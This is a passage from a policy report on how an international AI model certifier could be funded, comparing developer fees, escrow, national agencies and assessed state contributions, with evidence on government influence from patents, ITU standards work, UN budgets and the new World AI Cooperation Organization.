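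A similar rule would suit an AI certifier. It would let examiners test a model and question its engineers but not take the weights. The Commerce Department would have to write that rule, because the existing exemption for friendly governments would not cover the certifier. An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are "cooperating governments", a group that does not include China, so the United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify either.

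### Two national certifiers

Alternatively, OpenAI could pay an American certifier and Moonshot a Chinese one, with each certifier accepting the other's results. No fee would pass between the two countries, and neither developer would have to show an unreleased model to foreigners.

Makers of electrical goods already use a similar system, run by the International Electrotechnical Commission. A manufacturer pays one national certification body to test a product against an international standard. Bodies in other member countries, including the United States and China, can then use the test report to issue their own certificates, adding tests only where national requirements differ.

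US and Chinese aviation regulators also agreed in 2017 on procedures for relying on each other's aircraft safety work. Yet China set its own conditions before letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. Mutual acceptance depends on continued trust, and either side can stop accepting the other's work at any time.

The certifiers would find it harder to trust each other's verdicts on AI than on electrical appliances. Buyers can take an appliance apart, but the Chinese certifier could not check an American verdict on a closed model without access to the model. Each certifier could send observers to some of the other's examinations, though this would raise the staffing and export questions again on a smaller scale. They could start with open-weight models, which both can lawfully download. If they tested the same model against the same published standard and got very different results, they would know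 to improve their methods before relying on each other's certificates.

### Three ways of collecting the fee

#### Direct payment

Each developer could pay the certifier under its own contract. Separate contracts make it clear who has paid for what, so sanctions checks are easier and a problem with one developer need not delay the others. But a developer that still owes money when the results arrive could refuse to pay because it dislikes the results.

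#### Payment through a national agency

A national agency could collect the fees from its country's developers and forward them, as patent offices do for WIPO. If five Chinese developers each owed $5 million, they could pay the agency in yuan and the certifier would receive a single transfer of $25 million.

Beijing could then stop all five payments by delaying one transfer, or demand something from the certifier before releasing the money. The fee would resemble a state contribution, even though the developers had supplied it. An American agency would probably also need a statute, because federal law generally requires officials to deposit money they receive in the Treasury, and only Congress can authorise spending it.

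If the five developers' payments were pooled and Treasury had blocked one of the developers, a bank subject to American law might freeze the whole transfer while it worked out whose money was in it. The agency should keep each payment separate and tell the bank which developer it came from.

An agency also may not do anything on a listed company's behalf that the company is barred from doing itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns against acting as a front for a listed company, and the warning covers unrelated organisations as well as affiliates. The Bureau's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* separately bans any action taken with intent to evade the export rules. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

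Forwarding Zhipu's fee would not normally make the agency a front, because Zhipu may pay a lawful fee in its own name. The agency would be a front if it were used to pass unlicensed test tools back to Zhipu. If Treasury had put Zhipu on its blocking list, the payment itself would be forbidden. Sending it through an agency would not make it lawful and would involve more people in the breach.

#### An escrow account

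A neutral bank could hold the money in escrow, releasing it only when agreed conditions are met. The procedure might be:

1. The developer pays the fee into the account before the examination starts.
2. The certifier delivers its report to the developer, and an independent person confirms the delivery to the bank without sending it the report.
3. The bank pays the certifier, whether or not the model passed.
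4. If the examination does not go ahead, the bank returns the money to the developer.

This would stop a developer from withholding payment after a bad result, but it would give much less protection against sanctions. If the US Treasury blocked the certifier, an American bank would normally have to freeze the account because the certifier has a claim on the money, and a Swiss bank with American business might do the same.

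Holding money in a neutral country can do little to keep it available, as Iran found in Qatar. In September 2023 the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian oil money to move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, where Iran could use it for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American and Qatari officials agreed to keep Iran from using the money.

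A bank with official backing might be more dependable. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which mainly serves central banks, has held about $3.5 billion of Afghanistan's reserves for a Swiss foundation since 2022. But the foundation had American and Swiss government support, and a certifier would probably need similar support to open an account there.

For a private certifier, the best compromise seems to be a separate escrow account for each developer, refilled every quarter. This keeps the developers' payments separate and limits how much money a freeze could lock up. Collection through national agencies fits a treaty organisation better, since its member governments would already have agreed to take part.

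### Competition law

Developers are competitors, so an agreement to use the same certifier can raise antitrust problems. American courts generally accept joint standards and certification, but companies have used them to harm rivals. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with a competitor used their volunteer positions in the society to produce a letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme.

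A 2004 statute gives standards organisations some protection, including when they assess whether products meet a standard. Courts must weigh the benefits of the activity against the harm, and an organisation that has notified the authorities can limit its liability to actual damages instead of three times that amount. Member companies do not get the same protection.

The certifier should set its own fees, without a committee of developers. If developers agreed on the most they would pay, they could face claims that they had fixed a purchase price. Agreeing to add the same surcharge to customers' bills would be riskier still, and so would jointly promising not to release uncertified models, because that promise could delay products or shut out a smaller rival. If the fee depends on revenue or computing power, the certifier will need confidential figures from each developer and must keep them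 from the others.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans price-fixing too, but it can exempt agreements that unify standards if consumers share the benefits and the agreements do not severely restrict competition. A Chinese developer could not safely assume that an instruction from Beijing would protect it in an American court. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, the makers said Chinese law had required them to. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges did not have to accept the Chinese government's account of its own law as conclusive. The makers won on appeal in 2021, about sixteen years after the lawsuits began.

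Before signing anything, the developers could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a government case, but private companies could still sue.

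## Testing whether a fee carries a government's influence

A certifier's legal form does not determine how much influence a payer's government would have over it. A fee could give the developer's home government influence in four ways. The government might reimburse the fee, so that the money comes from the state. The payment might give the developer votes or posts at the certifier, which it then uses as officials wish. The developer might attach conditions to the money, or threaten to stop paying unless the certifier changes a decision.

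| How the fee could carry influence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state reimburses it | Grant records, subsidy rules or tax breaks linked to the payment | Companies keep paying after the subsidy ends |
| It buys votes or posts | Larger payers hold more votes or posts, and companies from one country vote together | Companies from one country often vote against each other |
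| It comes with conditions | Gift agreements, and work that follows the donor's priorities | The governing body sets the work and payers cannot alter it |
| The payer threatens to stop | Letters or minutes, and decisions that change after a threat | The body loses the money and keeps its decision |

A shared certifier has no records to examine yet, so the nearest evidence comes from patents, telecommunications standards and UN agencies.

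### When the state reimburses the fee

For years, Chinese local governments paid companies to patent their inventions abroad. Shanghai gave 50,000 yuan (about $7,700) for each foreign patent obtained through WIPO's international system, and 40,000 yuan for each one obtained by applying directly to a foreign patent office. According to China IP Law Update, subsidies were probably a major reason for the growth in Chinese international applications.

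In January 2021, two weeks after the US patent office published a report on the subject, China's patent office (CNIPA) announced the end of these subsidies. Its notice, *More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications*, said that applications without real innovation wasted public resources. Local governments had to stop subsidising applications by the end of June 2021 and phase out payments for granted patents before 2025, according to Xinhua's *China to cancel all patent subsidies* (2021). A later notice told them to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

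According to WIPO, Chinese applicants filed about 59,000 international applications in 2019 and 68,700 in 2020. The total then stayed close to 70,000 until 2024 and rose again in 2025, when the subsidies should have ended completely. Withdrawing the subsidies may have stopped the rapid growth, but most applicants seem to have been willing to pay the fees themselves.

The evidence from national patent offices is less clear. Managing IP's *Data* reported that Chinese companies' filings at major offices fell after the subsidies ended. Schwegman's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* reported that invention patent grants within China were almost 29 percent lower in that period than a year earlier, but National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) reported a drop of only 7 percent over the full year. Both articles on grants mention a crackdown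 on irregular applications as another possible cause.

Subsidies can also affect what companies apply for. South Africa became one of the top destinations for Chinese patent applications. Schwegman's *2024 Annual China Filing Statistics Released* suggests this may be because filing there was cheap and the subsidy for a foreign patent was high. If a government paid a flat reward for any international AI certificate, developers would have a similar reason to choose the cheapest certifier.

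Some government rewards are less visible than a grant. *Ending Patent Subsidies in China* (Yang, 2022) points out that patents help a Chinese company qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15 percent instead of 25 percent. At the lower rate, a company with taxable profits of 100 million yuan would save 10 million yuan a year, far more than most patent fees.

#### Rewards for standards and AI approvals

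Chinese local governments also pay for work on technical standards. *National and Association Standard Subsidies for Various Provinces and Cities in China* (2025), translated by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists schemes in 21 cities and provinces, though some have expired. Sichuan raised its payment for leading an international standard from 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A development zone in Shanxi offers 10 million yuan for leading an international standard and 1 million for helping to draft one.

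Beijing's city government pays up to 1 million yuan for an international standard but never more than the company's actual expenses, according to SESEC's *Provincial Measures of Subsidy Funds across China for Standardization* (2023). Shanxi pays a flat reward that could exceed the cost many times over, which would give a company a reason to pursue a standard it did not otherwise need.

At least two local governments already reward official approval of AI models. In December 2025 Chongqing's economic and information technology commission announced that it would pay 500,000 yuan to companies that register a generative AI model with the national cyberspace regulator for the first time. A Beijing development zone pays organisations up to half the cost of using a model, only if the model is registered with that regulator, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*. Neither scheme mentions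 an international certificate, but officials could easily add one.

When a government reimburses a fee, it affects whether companies pay more than it affects what the recipient decides. WIPO receives the same fee whether a company or its government ultimately pays. China became the largest source of international patent applications in 2019, but the Chinese candidate to lead WIPO lost the following year.

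### Whether Chinese companies act as a bloc

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 193 member states and about 800 paying companies, universities and other organisations. Companies that join as "Sector Members" can take part in standards work, read the working documents and have a say in approving new standards. In formal votes, each country has one vote, according to Clingendael's *The strategic reach of technical standards*.

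The US Congress ordered the study *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), which was written by Exovera, a defence contractor's subsidiary. It counted 16 Chinese members of the ITU in 2012 and 106 in July 2022, while American membership rose only from 114 to 118. Many of the new Chinese members were universities, which pay a reduced fee. In the ITU's standards branch, the United States still had slightly more Sector Members than China (29 to 26) and more associates (39 to 31), so American organisations probably paid at least as much as Chinese ones.

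American organisations proposed far less than Chinese ones. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, collected 49,076 written contributions, such as draft standards and suggested changes, that members submitted between 2000 and September 2022. Chinese organisations submitted 35 percent of them and American ones 9 percent. China's share grew from about 4 percent in 2002 to 31 percent in 2010 and 55 percent in 2021. Any influence this brought came from the staff who wrote the proposals, since the membership fees were similar.

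A large number of proposals does not show that a government is directing them. In Klotz's data, Korean organisations averaged about 400 contributions each, Chinese ones 217 and American ones 34. Exovera reports complaints from standards experts that many Chinese proposals are low quality and solve no real problem.

#### Proposals

There is better evidence that Chinese organisations coordinate their proposals. Exovera examined 2,766 ITU work items from 2017 to 2022, of which 992 named supporting members. Chinese organisations supported 646 of the 992, or 65 percent. Seven of the eight organisations that supported more than 100 items were Chinese. Huawei supported 274, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which represents China at the ITU, supported 131.

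The ministry and the companies backed some of the same items, but the data cannot show which side influenced the other. Huawei's engineers may have persuaded the ministry as often as it instructed the company.

Coordination has not guaranteed success either. In 2019 Huawei and two state-owned telephone companies, working with the ministry, proposed a replacement for the internet's basic protocol. Critics feared it would give governments more control over internet use. According to Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice*, the proposal stalled because it lacked technical detail and met political resistance, though coordination among Chinese companies and state institutes is growing.

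#### Votes

The ITU does not publish a voting record, and votes may matter little there, since only two of the 2,766 work items ended as "not approved". The best-documented votes took place at 3GPP, an industry partnership that writes specifications for mobile networks. In 2016 its members chose error-correction codes for 5G. Huawei backed a code called Polar, and the American company Qualcomm led support for a rival called LDPC.

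Chinese companies split in the first vote, which decided the code for carrying data. According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei chose Polar alone, Lenovo chose LDPC, and most Chinese manufacturers preferred a combination of the two. LDPC won. A month later, Lenovo supported Polar for the control channel, which manages the connection, and Polar won that vote.

When the details spread online in China in 2018, Lenovo faced a public backlash over its first vote. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, said the company had later supported Huawei to protect its own interests and national industrial development, according to WRAL TechWire's *Lenovo founder denies vicious charges that tech giant is selling out China* (2018). He also wrote that Chinese companies "should be united", Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reported. The 2016 votes suggest that Chinese companies were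 free to disagree, but the backlash gave them a reason not to do so again.

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also ordered Chinese delegates at at least two telecommunications meetings to vote for Huawei's proposal regardless of its technical merit, according to TelecomTV's *New report claims Beijing tries to “manipulate” the ITU*. But Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that when the US standards agency invited comments on Chinese influence that year, only three of 15 commenters alleged unfair behaviour and one described a specific incident. ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute, concluded that 3GPP's safeguards generally worked. Officials have probably directed some votes, but there is little evidence that they do so routinely.

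#### Posts

Chinese organisations have gained the most posts where there is little competition for them. In the ITU's 2017–2021 work period, 56 of 81 technical questions had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur leading the detailed work. China held only one of the 11 study-group chairs in the next period.

*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by Baron and Kanevskaia, found a similar limit at 3GPP and two other standards bodies, where Chinese participants made up a much smaller share of working-group chairs than of meeting attendees. Huawei sent the most people to each of the three bodies, and its employees held a disproportionate number of chairs, but so did employees of other large companies.

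A certifier could deny votes to those who pay it and still be influenced by whoever sends the most experts and proposals. It could reduce this risk by paying its own technical staff and limiting how many proposals each organisation may submit.

### What conditional money does to international bodies

Political scientists have mostly studied conditional payments at UN agencies and development banks, where donors "earmark" money for particular purposes. In Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, the political scientist Erin Graham explains that an agency's governing body does not directly control earmarked money, because the donor sets the conditions. Donors are usually states, but *Follow the Money* (2017) describes how rule changes in the twentieth century also let private organisations contribute, which gave them a way to gain influence.

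In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. They found that earmarked funding made projects less cost-effective and less successful, and attributed this partly to the extra reporting that donors required. The study measures how well projects worked, so it cannot show how often donors changed an organisation's policies.

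Donors can gain control through staff posts as well as through conditions on their money. Governments with more of their nationals on a UN agency's staff tend to earmark their money less strictly, which suggests that they treat posts and conditions as partial substitutes. A certifier that refused earmarked gifts but borrowed half its examiners from developers might therefore gain little independence.

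Suppose an American developer that keeps its own weights secret gave the certifier $3 million to study the dangers of open-weight models. The research could be honest and useful, but it would direct attention to Chinese competitors' products. A Chinese developer could do the same to American competitors by funding research on the risks of secrecy. An ordinary examination fee avoids this problem if every developer pays for the same tests.

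In *Funding Global Governance*, Daugirdas (2021) notes that few formal rules govern voluntary contributions to international organisations and argues that more should. A new certifier could write such rules before accepting its first contribution.

### The same test for American companies

Several American groups want the US government to help pay for American companies' standards work, as Chinese cities do for theirs. The Carnegie Endowment suggested subsidies, ITIF proposed a tax credit, and Exovera recommended grants and tax incentives for small businesses. For the sake of transparency, Exovera also wanted the United States to attach a condition to any additional money it gives standards organisations, requiring them to publish information about who writes each standard.

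Washington's greater leverage comes from contracts and licences, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. An American developer that wanted to keep its federal contracts might support the White House's position at the certifier even if it paid the whole fee itself. Disclosing whether a government had reimbursed the fee would not reveal this pressure.

The United States has also changed how standards bodies treat their members, and it did so through export rules rather than fees. Baron and Kanevskaia report that 3GPP, like IEEE, issued a statement in 2019 about dealing with companies on the Entity List and backed down after members objected. The rules thus affected these bodies more immediately than any membership payment is known to have done.

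A certifier could test for such pressure by comparing what developers said before and after important government decisions. For example, three American developers might drop their objections to a rule in the same week that the Commerce Department approved their export licences. This would deserve investigation if it happened repeatedly, since a single coincidence would prove little. The certifier could apply the same test to Chinese developers waiting for the cyberspace regulator to approve their models.

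### What a payer could bargain with

The strongest argument against taking Chinese developers' money is that outsiders cannot reliably separate the companies from the state. Chinese law lets officials demand help in secret, local governments subsidise standards work, and the industry ministry supports proposals alongside companies it regulates. The Heritage Foundation's *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* presents China's growing presence at the union as the result of a state effort. The split over 5G codes does not refute the argument, because Beijing could leave most decisions to the companies and intervene only in the few it cared about.

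Supporters of accepting the money could concede these points and still question what Beijing would gain. If every developer pays a fixed price for the same examination and none has a vote, a developer acting on government orders has little to bargain with. China gained influence at the ITU through proposals, delegates and posts, and paying a certification fee need not bring any of these.

The second argument seems stronger, but a payer can always leave. If a certifier had ten customers paying equal fees, four Chinese and six American, Beijing could threaten 40 percent of its income and Washington 60 percent. Taking away the developers' votes would leave this threat in place, but a financial reserve would reduce it. A certifier that cost $50 million a year to run would need $30 million in reserve to keep working for a year without the American fees.

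### Whether assessed contributions avoid the problem

Governments can use assessed contributions as leverage too. In the 1990s the US Congress withheld part of the country's UN dues, then offered to pay more than $900 million in arrears if the UN made certain changes, including lowering the American share. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the cap on any country's share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent.

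Such threats do not always work. In 2011 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine, although American law would then require the United States to stop paying. UNESCO lost 22 percent of its regular budget but did not reverse the decision.

Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Financing the United Nations* lists the unequal influence of member states among the problems of UN funding, and recommends reforming assessed contributions as well as making voluntary ones more transparent. So assessed contributions are not necessarily more neutral than fees. A state that pays an assessed contribution normally also has a vote on the budget, whereas a certifier could deny its customers one.

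Assessed contributions have two advantages over developers' fees. A member that falls behind still owes the money, and at the UN it can lose its General Assembly vote once its arrears reach two years' dues. A developer that ends its contract may owe nothing more. The UN also caps any one government's share of its regular budget at 22 percent, well below the 40 or 60 percent of a small certifier's funding that Beijing or Washington might control.

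### A checklist for judging a certifier

Anyone judging a proposed certifier can ask five questions:

1. **Does it publish every payment?** The list should give the payer, amount, date and purpose, and include gifts and borrowed staff. It should also show late payments, which may be the first sign of pressure.
2. **Must developers disclose reimbursement?** Each could sign an annual statement of any grant, reward or tax break linked to its certificate. The certifier could compare these statements with published subsidy schemes, though it would probably miss a secret refund.
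3. **Are payers without votes?** Developers should be able to comment on draft standards but not choose the board, set the budget or decide who passes.
4. **Do developers pay equal fees for equal work?** A published formula based on the hours and computing power needed would let outsiders check the bill. Fees based on revenue would make the certifier more dependent on its richest customers.
5. **Do the people who decide know who has paid?** Finance staff could handle all payments and give the decision panel test results under code numbers. With only ten customers, the panel might still guess which developer made a model, but it need not know whether that developer is late with its fee, receives a subsidy or has threatened to leave.

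## Fees or assessed contributions: what governments would accept

Governments have said little publicly about how they would want to fund an international AI certifier. Better evidence comes from what they have signed for a related body, how they share the costs of international organisations, and whether they pay. China and 37 other states have signed an agreement for an AI organisation that its members would fund and companies could also contribute to. The United States has withheld dues and left dozens of international bodies, so Washington may find it easier to accept a fee that its companies pay.

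### How states share a bill

An assessed contribution starts with a budget that member states approve. A scale then gives each state a percentage of it. The best known is the United Nations scale, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Officials average each country's national income over the previous three and six years, in dollars.
2. They subtract an allowance for the foreign debt of many developing countries.
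3. They discount the income of countries where income per person is below the world average. The discount is 80 percent of the gap, so a country at half the average has 40 percent of its income left out.
4. They apply limits. Every country pays at least 0.001 percent, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent, and nobody pays more than 22 percent.

For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 percent of the UN regular budget, China 20.004 percent, and Japan, the third-largest contributor, just under 7 percent. China's share was about 1 percent in 2000 and 12 percent in 2019, so if a certifier adopted the UN scale, countries' shares of its budget could change quickly.

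The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, divides its costs into units instead. Under rules it adopted in Dubai in September 2025, contribution classes start at one unit and rise one unit at a time to a top level that depends on the UN scale. Each country chooses its own class, considering its economic capacity and the UN scale. The least developed countries pay half a unit, and small island states with fewer than 200,000 people pay a tenth of a unit.

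If the members of an organisation with a $10 million budget chose 200 units in total, each unit would cost $50,000. A country in the 40-unit class would pay $2 million, a least developed country $25,000 and a very small island state $5,000.

The postal union presses countries that choose too low a class to move up, but does not force them. It invites them to add at least two units in each four-year cycle, and those that refuse lose a discount on the unit price. Countries must pay by the first day of the year, and interest of 5 percent a year starts in the fourth month. The link to the UN scale dates from 2022, according to the *Report of the Joint Sub Committee on the Review of Financial Contributions* (2025) from APPU, the postal union for Asia and the Pacific. Until then, APPU had tied its own classes to the global ones, and it had to look for another system.

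States have more freedom at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where they choose how many units to pay for and companies also pay to take part. A state's unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year for 2026 and 2027. A company's unit costs 63,600 francs, a fifth of the state price. Governments have taken just under 356 units, which brings in about 113 million francs a year. The United States has long taken 30, so it pays about 8 percent of the states' total, compared with 22 percent at the UN. The ITU Council has provisionally kept the state price unchanged for 2028 to 2031 so that governments can plan ahead.

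Some international bodies base a state's contribution on its industry as well as its income. The International Civil Aviation Organization bases a quarter of each state's share on its airlines' capacity. The International Maritime Organization relies mainly on the tonnage of a country's ships, which makes Liberia and Panama two of its largest payers. States could fund an AI certifier similarly, by basing shares on their developers' revenue or computing power. Each government would receive the bill and hold the vote, but countries without frontier developers would pay little.

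### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI whose founding agreement covers funding by both states and companies. China proposed it in 2025 and will host it in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Most of the founders are African or Asian countries, but Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus also signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

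Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members by 9 November.

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, making China the first state to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

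#### What Article 9 allows

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has published an analysis of the agreement. According to his account, Article 9 provides for three kinds of income:

- **Annual contributions from member states.** The Council, on which all members sit, sets these on a scale based on the postal union's classes. It may also consider each member's level of development and capacity to pay.
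- **Contributions from others.** These can come from companies, individuals, international organisations and governments. The Council must approve them, and they may not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes.
- **Lawful revenue from "cooperative projects".** Magliveras presumes that this means paid services to states or other international organisations.

A certification fee might count as project revenue, though this is an inference. WAICO's listed functions include aligning governance rules and technical standards for civilian AI, helping countries build AI capacity and encouraging open-source development, but not inspecting or certifying developers. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so members could add a certifier later without founding another organisation.

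Magliveras describes the postal system as having ten contribution classes plus one for the least developed countries, but the rules in force since January 2026 no longer include that fixed list. If WAICO's Council follows the current rules, its members will in effect pay according to a version of the UN scale, with some freedom to choose.

The scale would make WAICO very dependent on China. Russia and Brazil are probably the next largest economies among the founders, and the UN assesses them at about 3.5 percent combined, against China's 20 percent. If WAICO divided its budget in the same proportions, China would pay well over half, and probably around three-quarters. Nothing in Magliveras's account suggests that the agreement copies the UN's 22 percent limit. The Council could add one, but the other founders would then have to pay the rest or accept a much smaller budget.

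#### Who would decide on company money

The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least 26 of the 38 members (two-thirds) must attend. If 26 attended and all voted, 18 could accept or refuse a company's donation.

The numbers would be much smaller at first if only a few states ratified. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could hold a meeting and one could pass a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. He also says 13 votes could pass a decision with 29 members, but two-thirds of the 20 members needed for a quorum is 14. His broader concern still holds, because with three members, China and one other government could accept a Chinese developer's money on behalf of an organisation that 38 states had signed up to.

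An American developer would need legal advice before offering WAICO anything, because Iran and Cuba are founding members. Their membership would not by itself make a payment unlawful, but American sanctions cover most services to either country. A donation that helped pay to train engineers in Tehran, for example, could breach them. Treasury's general licences for UN bodies do not cover WAICO because it is outside the UN.

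#### How far the agreement counts as evidence

By signing, these 38 governments accepted a text that lets companies contribute but keeps states in charge of the money. It is less clear whether they will pay much themselves, because WAICO has not published a budget or a list of contribution classes. Many may have joined for the benefits, since China says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. A country that expects free training and computing power has little reason to object to a funding clause.

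The agreement also provides no evidence about American views. China is the only founder named in these accounts that is home to a leading frontier developer. TNW reported that few major American technology companies attended the Shanghai conference that followed the signing. Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out because it already has a binding AI law.

### What states without frontier developers might prefer

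Developing countries have long defended assessed contributions at the UN. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 of them, usually negotiates on budgets with China. The group holds that members should pay in full, on time and without conditions, in line with their capacity to pay. It has called the ceiling on the largest payer's share a political compromise that distorts the scale of assessments.

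China takes the same position and regularly urges the United States to pay what it owes. On AI, China has told the UN that a few developed countries must not dictate global rules, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, which summarises a Chinese institute's analysis. The institute expects WAICO to have a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries.

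UN Secretary-General António Guterres objected to control of AI by companies as well as by rich states, telling the Shanghai conference that it could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He wanted every nation to have a seat.

These statements suggest why a government such as Kenya's, which signed the WAICO agreement, might prefer assessments, although none of them is about paying a certifier. If developers supplied all the money, Kenya would pay nothing but might have no say in the standard, even though Kenyans would use the certified models. With an assessment, even a very poor country could claim a vote as a paying member. On the UN scale, the least developed countries would each pay between $1,000 and $10,000 towards a budget of $100 million.

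The same governments might also doubt that a certifier dependent on fees from ten customers would fail one of them. With assessed contributions, the certifier would depend on the largest member states instead, but small states have much more experience bargaining with large ones in a voting body than with companies like Anthropic or Alibaba.

#### Why some might still prefer fees

A middle-income country might prefer a fee, which would put the cost on the companies that sell the models. If its share of the UN scale were 0.5 percent, it would pay $500,000 a year towards a $100 million budget, mostly to inspect companies that it neither hosts nor taxes. If the United States refused to join and the other countries covered the gap in proportion to their shares, the bill would rise to about $641,000.

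Many countries that belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency have no nuclear power stations, and since the 1970s the agency has charged some poorer members less for nuclear inspections than its usual scale would require. An AI certifier that relied on assessed contributions would probably face demands for the same discount.

In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI capacity, and said this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. He was talking about training and infrastructure, but governments that find the comparison persuasive would probably also apply it to inspections.

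Richer governments have accepted both fees and public funding at home. Under the European Union's AI Act, the makers of some high-risk systems pay private "notified bodies" to assess them. Britain uses taxes to fund its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. These precedents don't show what Britain or the EU would want from an international body, though it would be odd for European governments to object in principle to developers paying for an assessment.

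States can combine funding methods. The Universal Postal Union's 2026 budget allocates about 1.43 million francs to a programme on data and an index of postal development. Assessed contributions cover 636,078 francs of this, voluntary contributions 480,000 and sales of products and services 312,500. A certifier could similarly use assessed contributions to write the standard, with states voting on the rules they had paid for, and charge companies fees for examining their models.

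### The American record

#### Late payment and arrears

The American fiscal year begins in October, and since the 1980s the United States has paid most of its UN dues in the last months of the calendar year they were meant to fund. In February 2026 it owed about $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget, by far the largest debt of any member, and around $2 billion for peacekeeping. It paid about $160 million that month.

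Congressional approval does not guarantee that the money will be paid. In August 2025 the White House held back about $520 million that Congress had approved for contributions to international organisations. It did so late enough in the fiscal year that its authority to spend the money expired before Congress acted. A certifier that relied on assessed contributions from the United States would have to persuade both Congress and the President every year.

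China has paid its UN dues in full in recent years, though often late in the year. Late payment is a smaller problem than non-payment, but it could leave an organisation funded equally by the two governments with very little cash by the summer.

#### Legal caps

Congress also bars the United States, under a 1972 statute, from paying more than 25 percent of the annual assessment of the UN or an affiliated agency. A 1994 statute applies the same limit to peacekeeping, where the UN scale puts the American share at about 26 percent. The UN still bills the United States for the difference, which has added to the arrears.

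The 1972 limit would matter if the two governments set up the certifier as a UN agency and split its costs between themselves. The American share would be more than half, so Congress would have to make an exception. A body outside the UN would avoid the limit, but Congress would still have to approve the money.

#### Withdrawals

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. The withdrawal took effect a year later, with about $260 million in American dues unpaid. In July 2025 the administration announced that the United States would also leave UNESCO, effective 31 December 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave or stop funding 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN bodies.

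A state that withdraws from an international organisation still formally owes its unpaid dues. WAICO's agreement, for example, preserves that debt and requires members to give at least a year's notice before leaving. But an international organisation has no practical way to collect from a large state that refuses to pay, as the World Health Organization has found.

The list of 66 left out the telecommunication, postal, patent and civil aviation agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States stayed in all of them. An official told the Associated Press that the administration wanted to concentrate on standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, such as the ITU. An AI certifier would fit that description, so Washington would not necessarily refuse to join one, despite its withdrawal from other bodies.

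The United States might join the certifier and then bargain over the terms. In October 2018 it gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union because low international rates for small packages helped Chinese sellers at American companies' expense. It cancelled the withdrawal a year later, after members agreed to let countries such as the United States set their own rates.

#### What Washington would probably accept

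The US administration publicly opposes international regulation of AI. At a UN dialogue in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. American officials have not said whether they would object less to an international body if companies funded it.

The US government would probably accept fees. They need no appropriation and create no American arrears, and developers already pay for outside audits under the White House accord. The administration also seems to prefer giving money when it can control how it is used. In December 2025 it pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian work, with conditions on how the UN would distribute it, while leaving its regular dues unpaid. But a certifier funded only by fees would offer very little to the developing countries in WAICO, so they would probably find the arrangement that suits Washington best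 the hardest to support.

### Dividing a $100 million budget

The example below shows how the choice of method changes what each country pays. It counts a developer's fee as part of its home country's share and rests on these assumptions:

- The certifier spends $100 million a year and has no other income.
- Its customers are Anthropic and OpenAI from the United States, and DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai from China. Google, Alibaba and other large groups are left out because they do not separately report what they earn from frontier models.
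- Revenue is for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's securities filing gave $17 billion, and The Next Web reported $10 billion for OpenAI.
- The four Chinese developers together earned $1 billion in the same quarter. This is a guess, and probably a generous one, since Z.ai and MiniMax reported less than $200 million between them for the whole of 2025.
- The certifier examines ten models a year, three from each American developer and one from each Chinese developer.
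- The UN scale is the one for 2025 to 2027. Applied to two states, it gives the United States 22 parts out of 42.004 and China the other 20.004.
- The mixed methods raise half the budget from equal fees per model and half from states.

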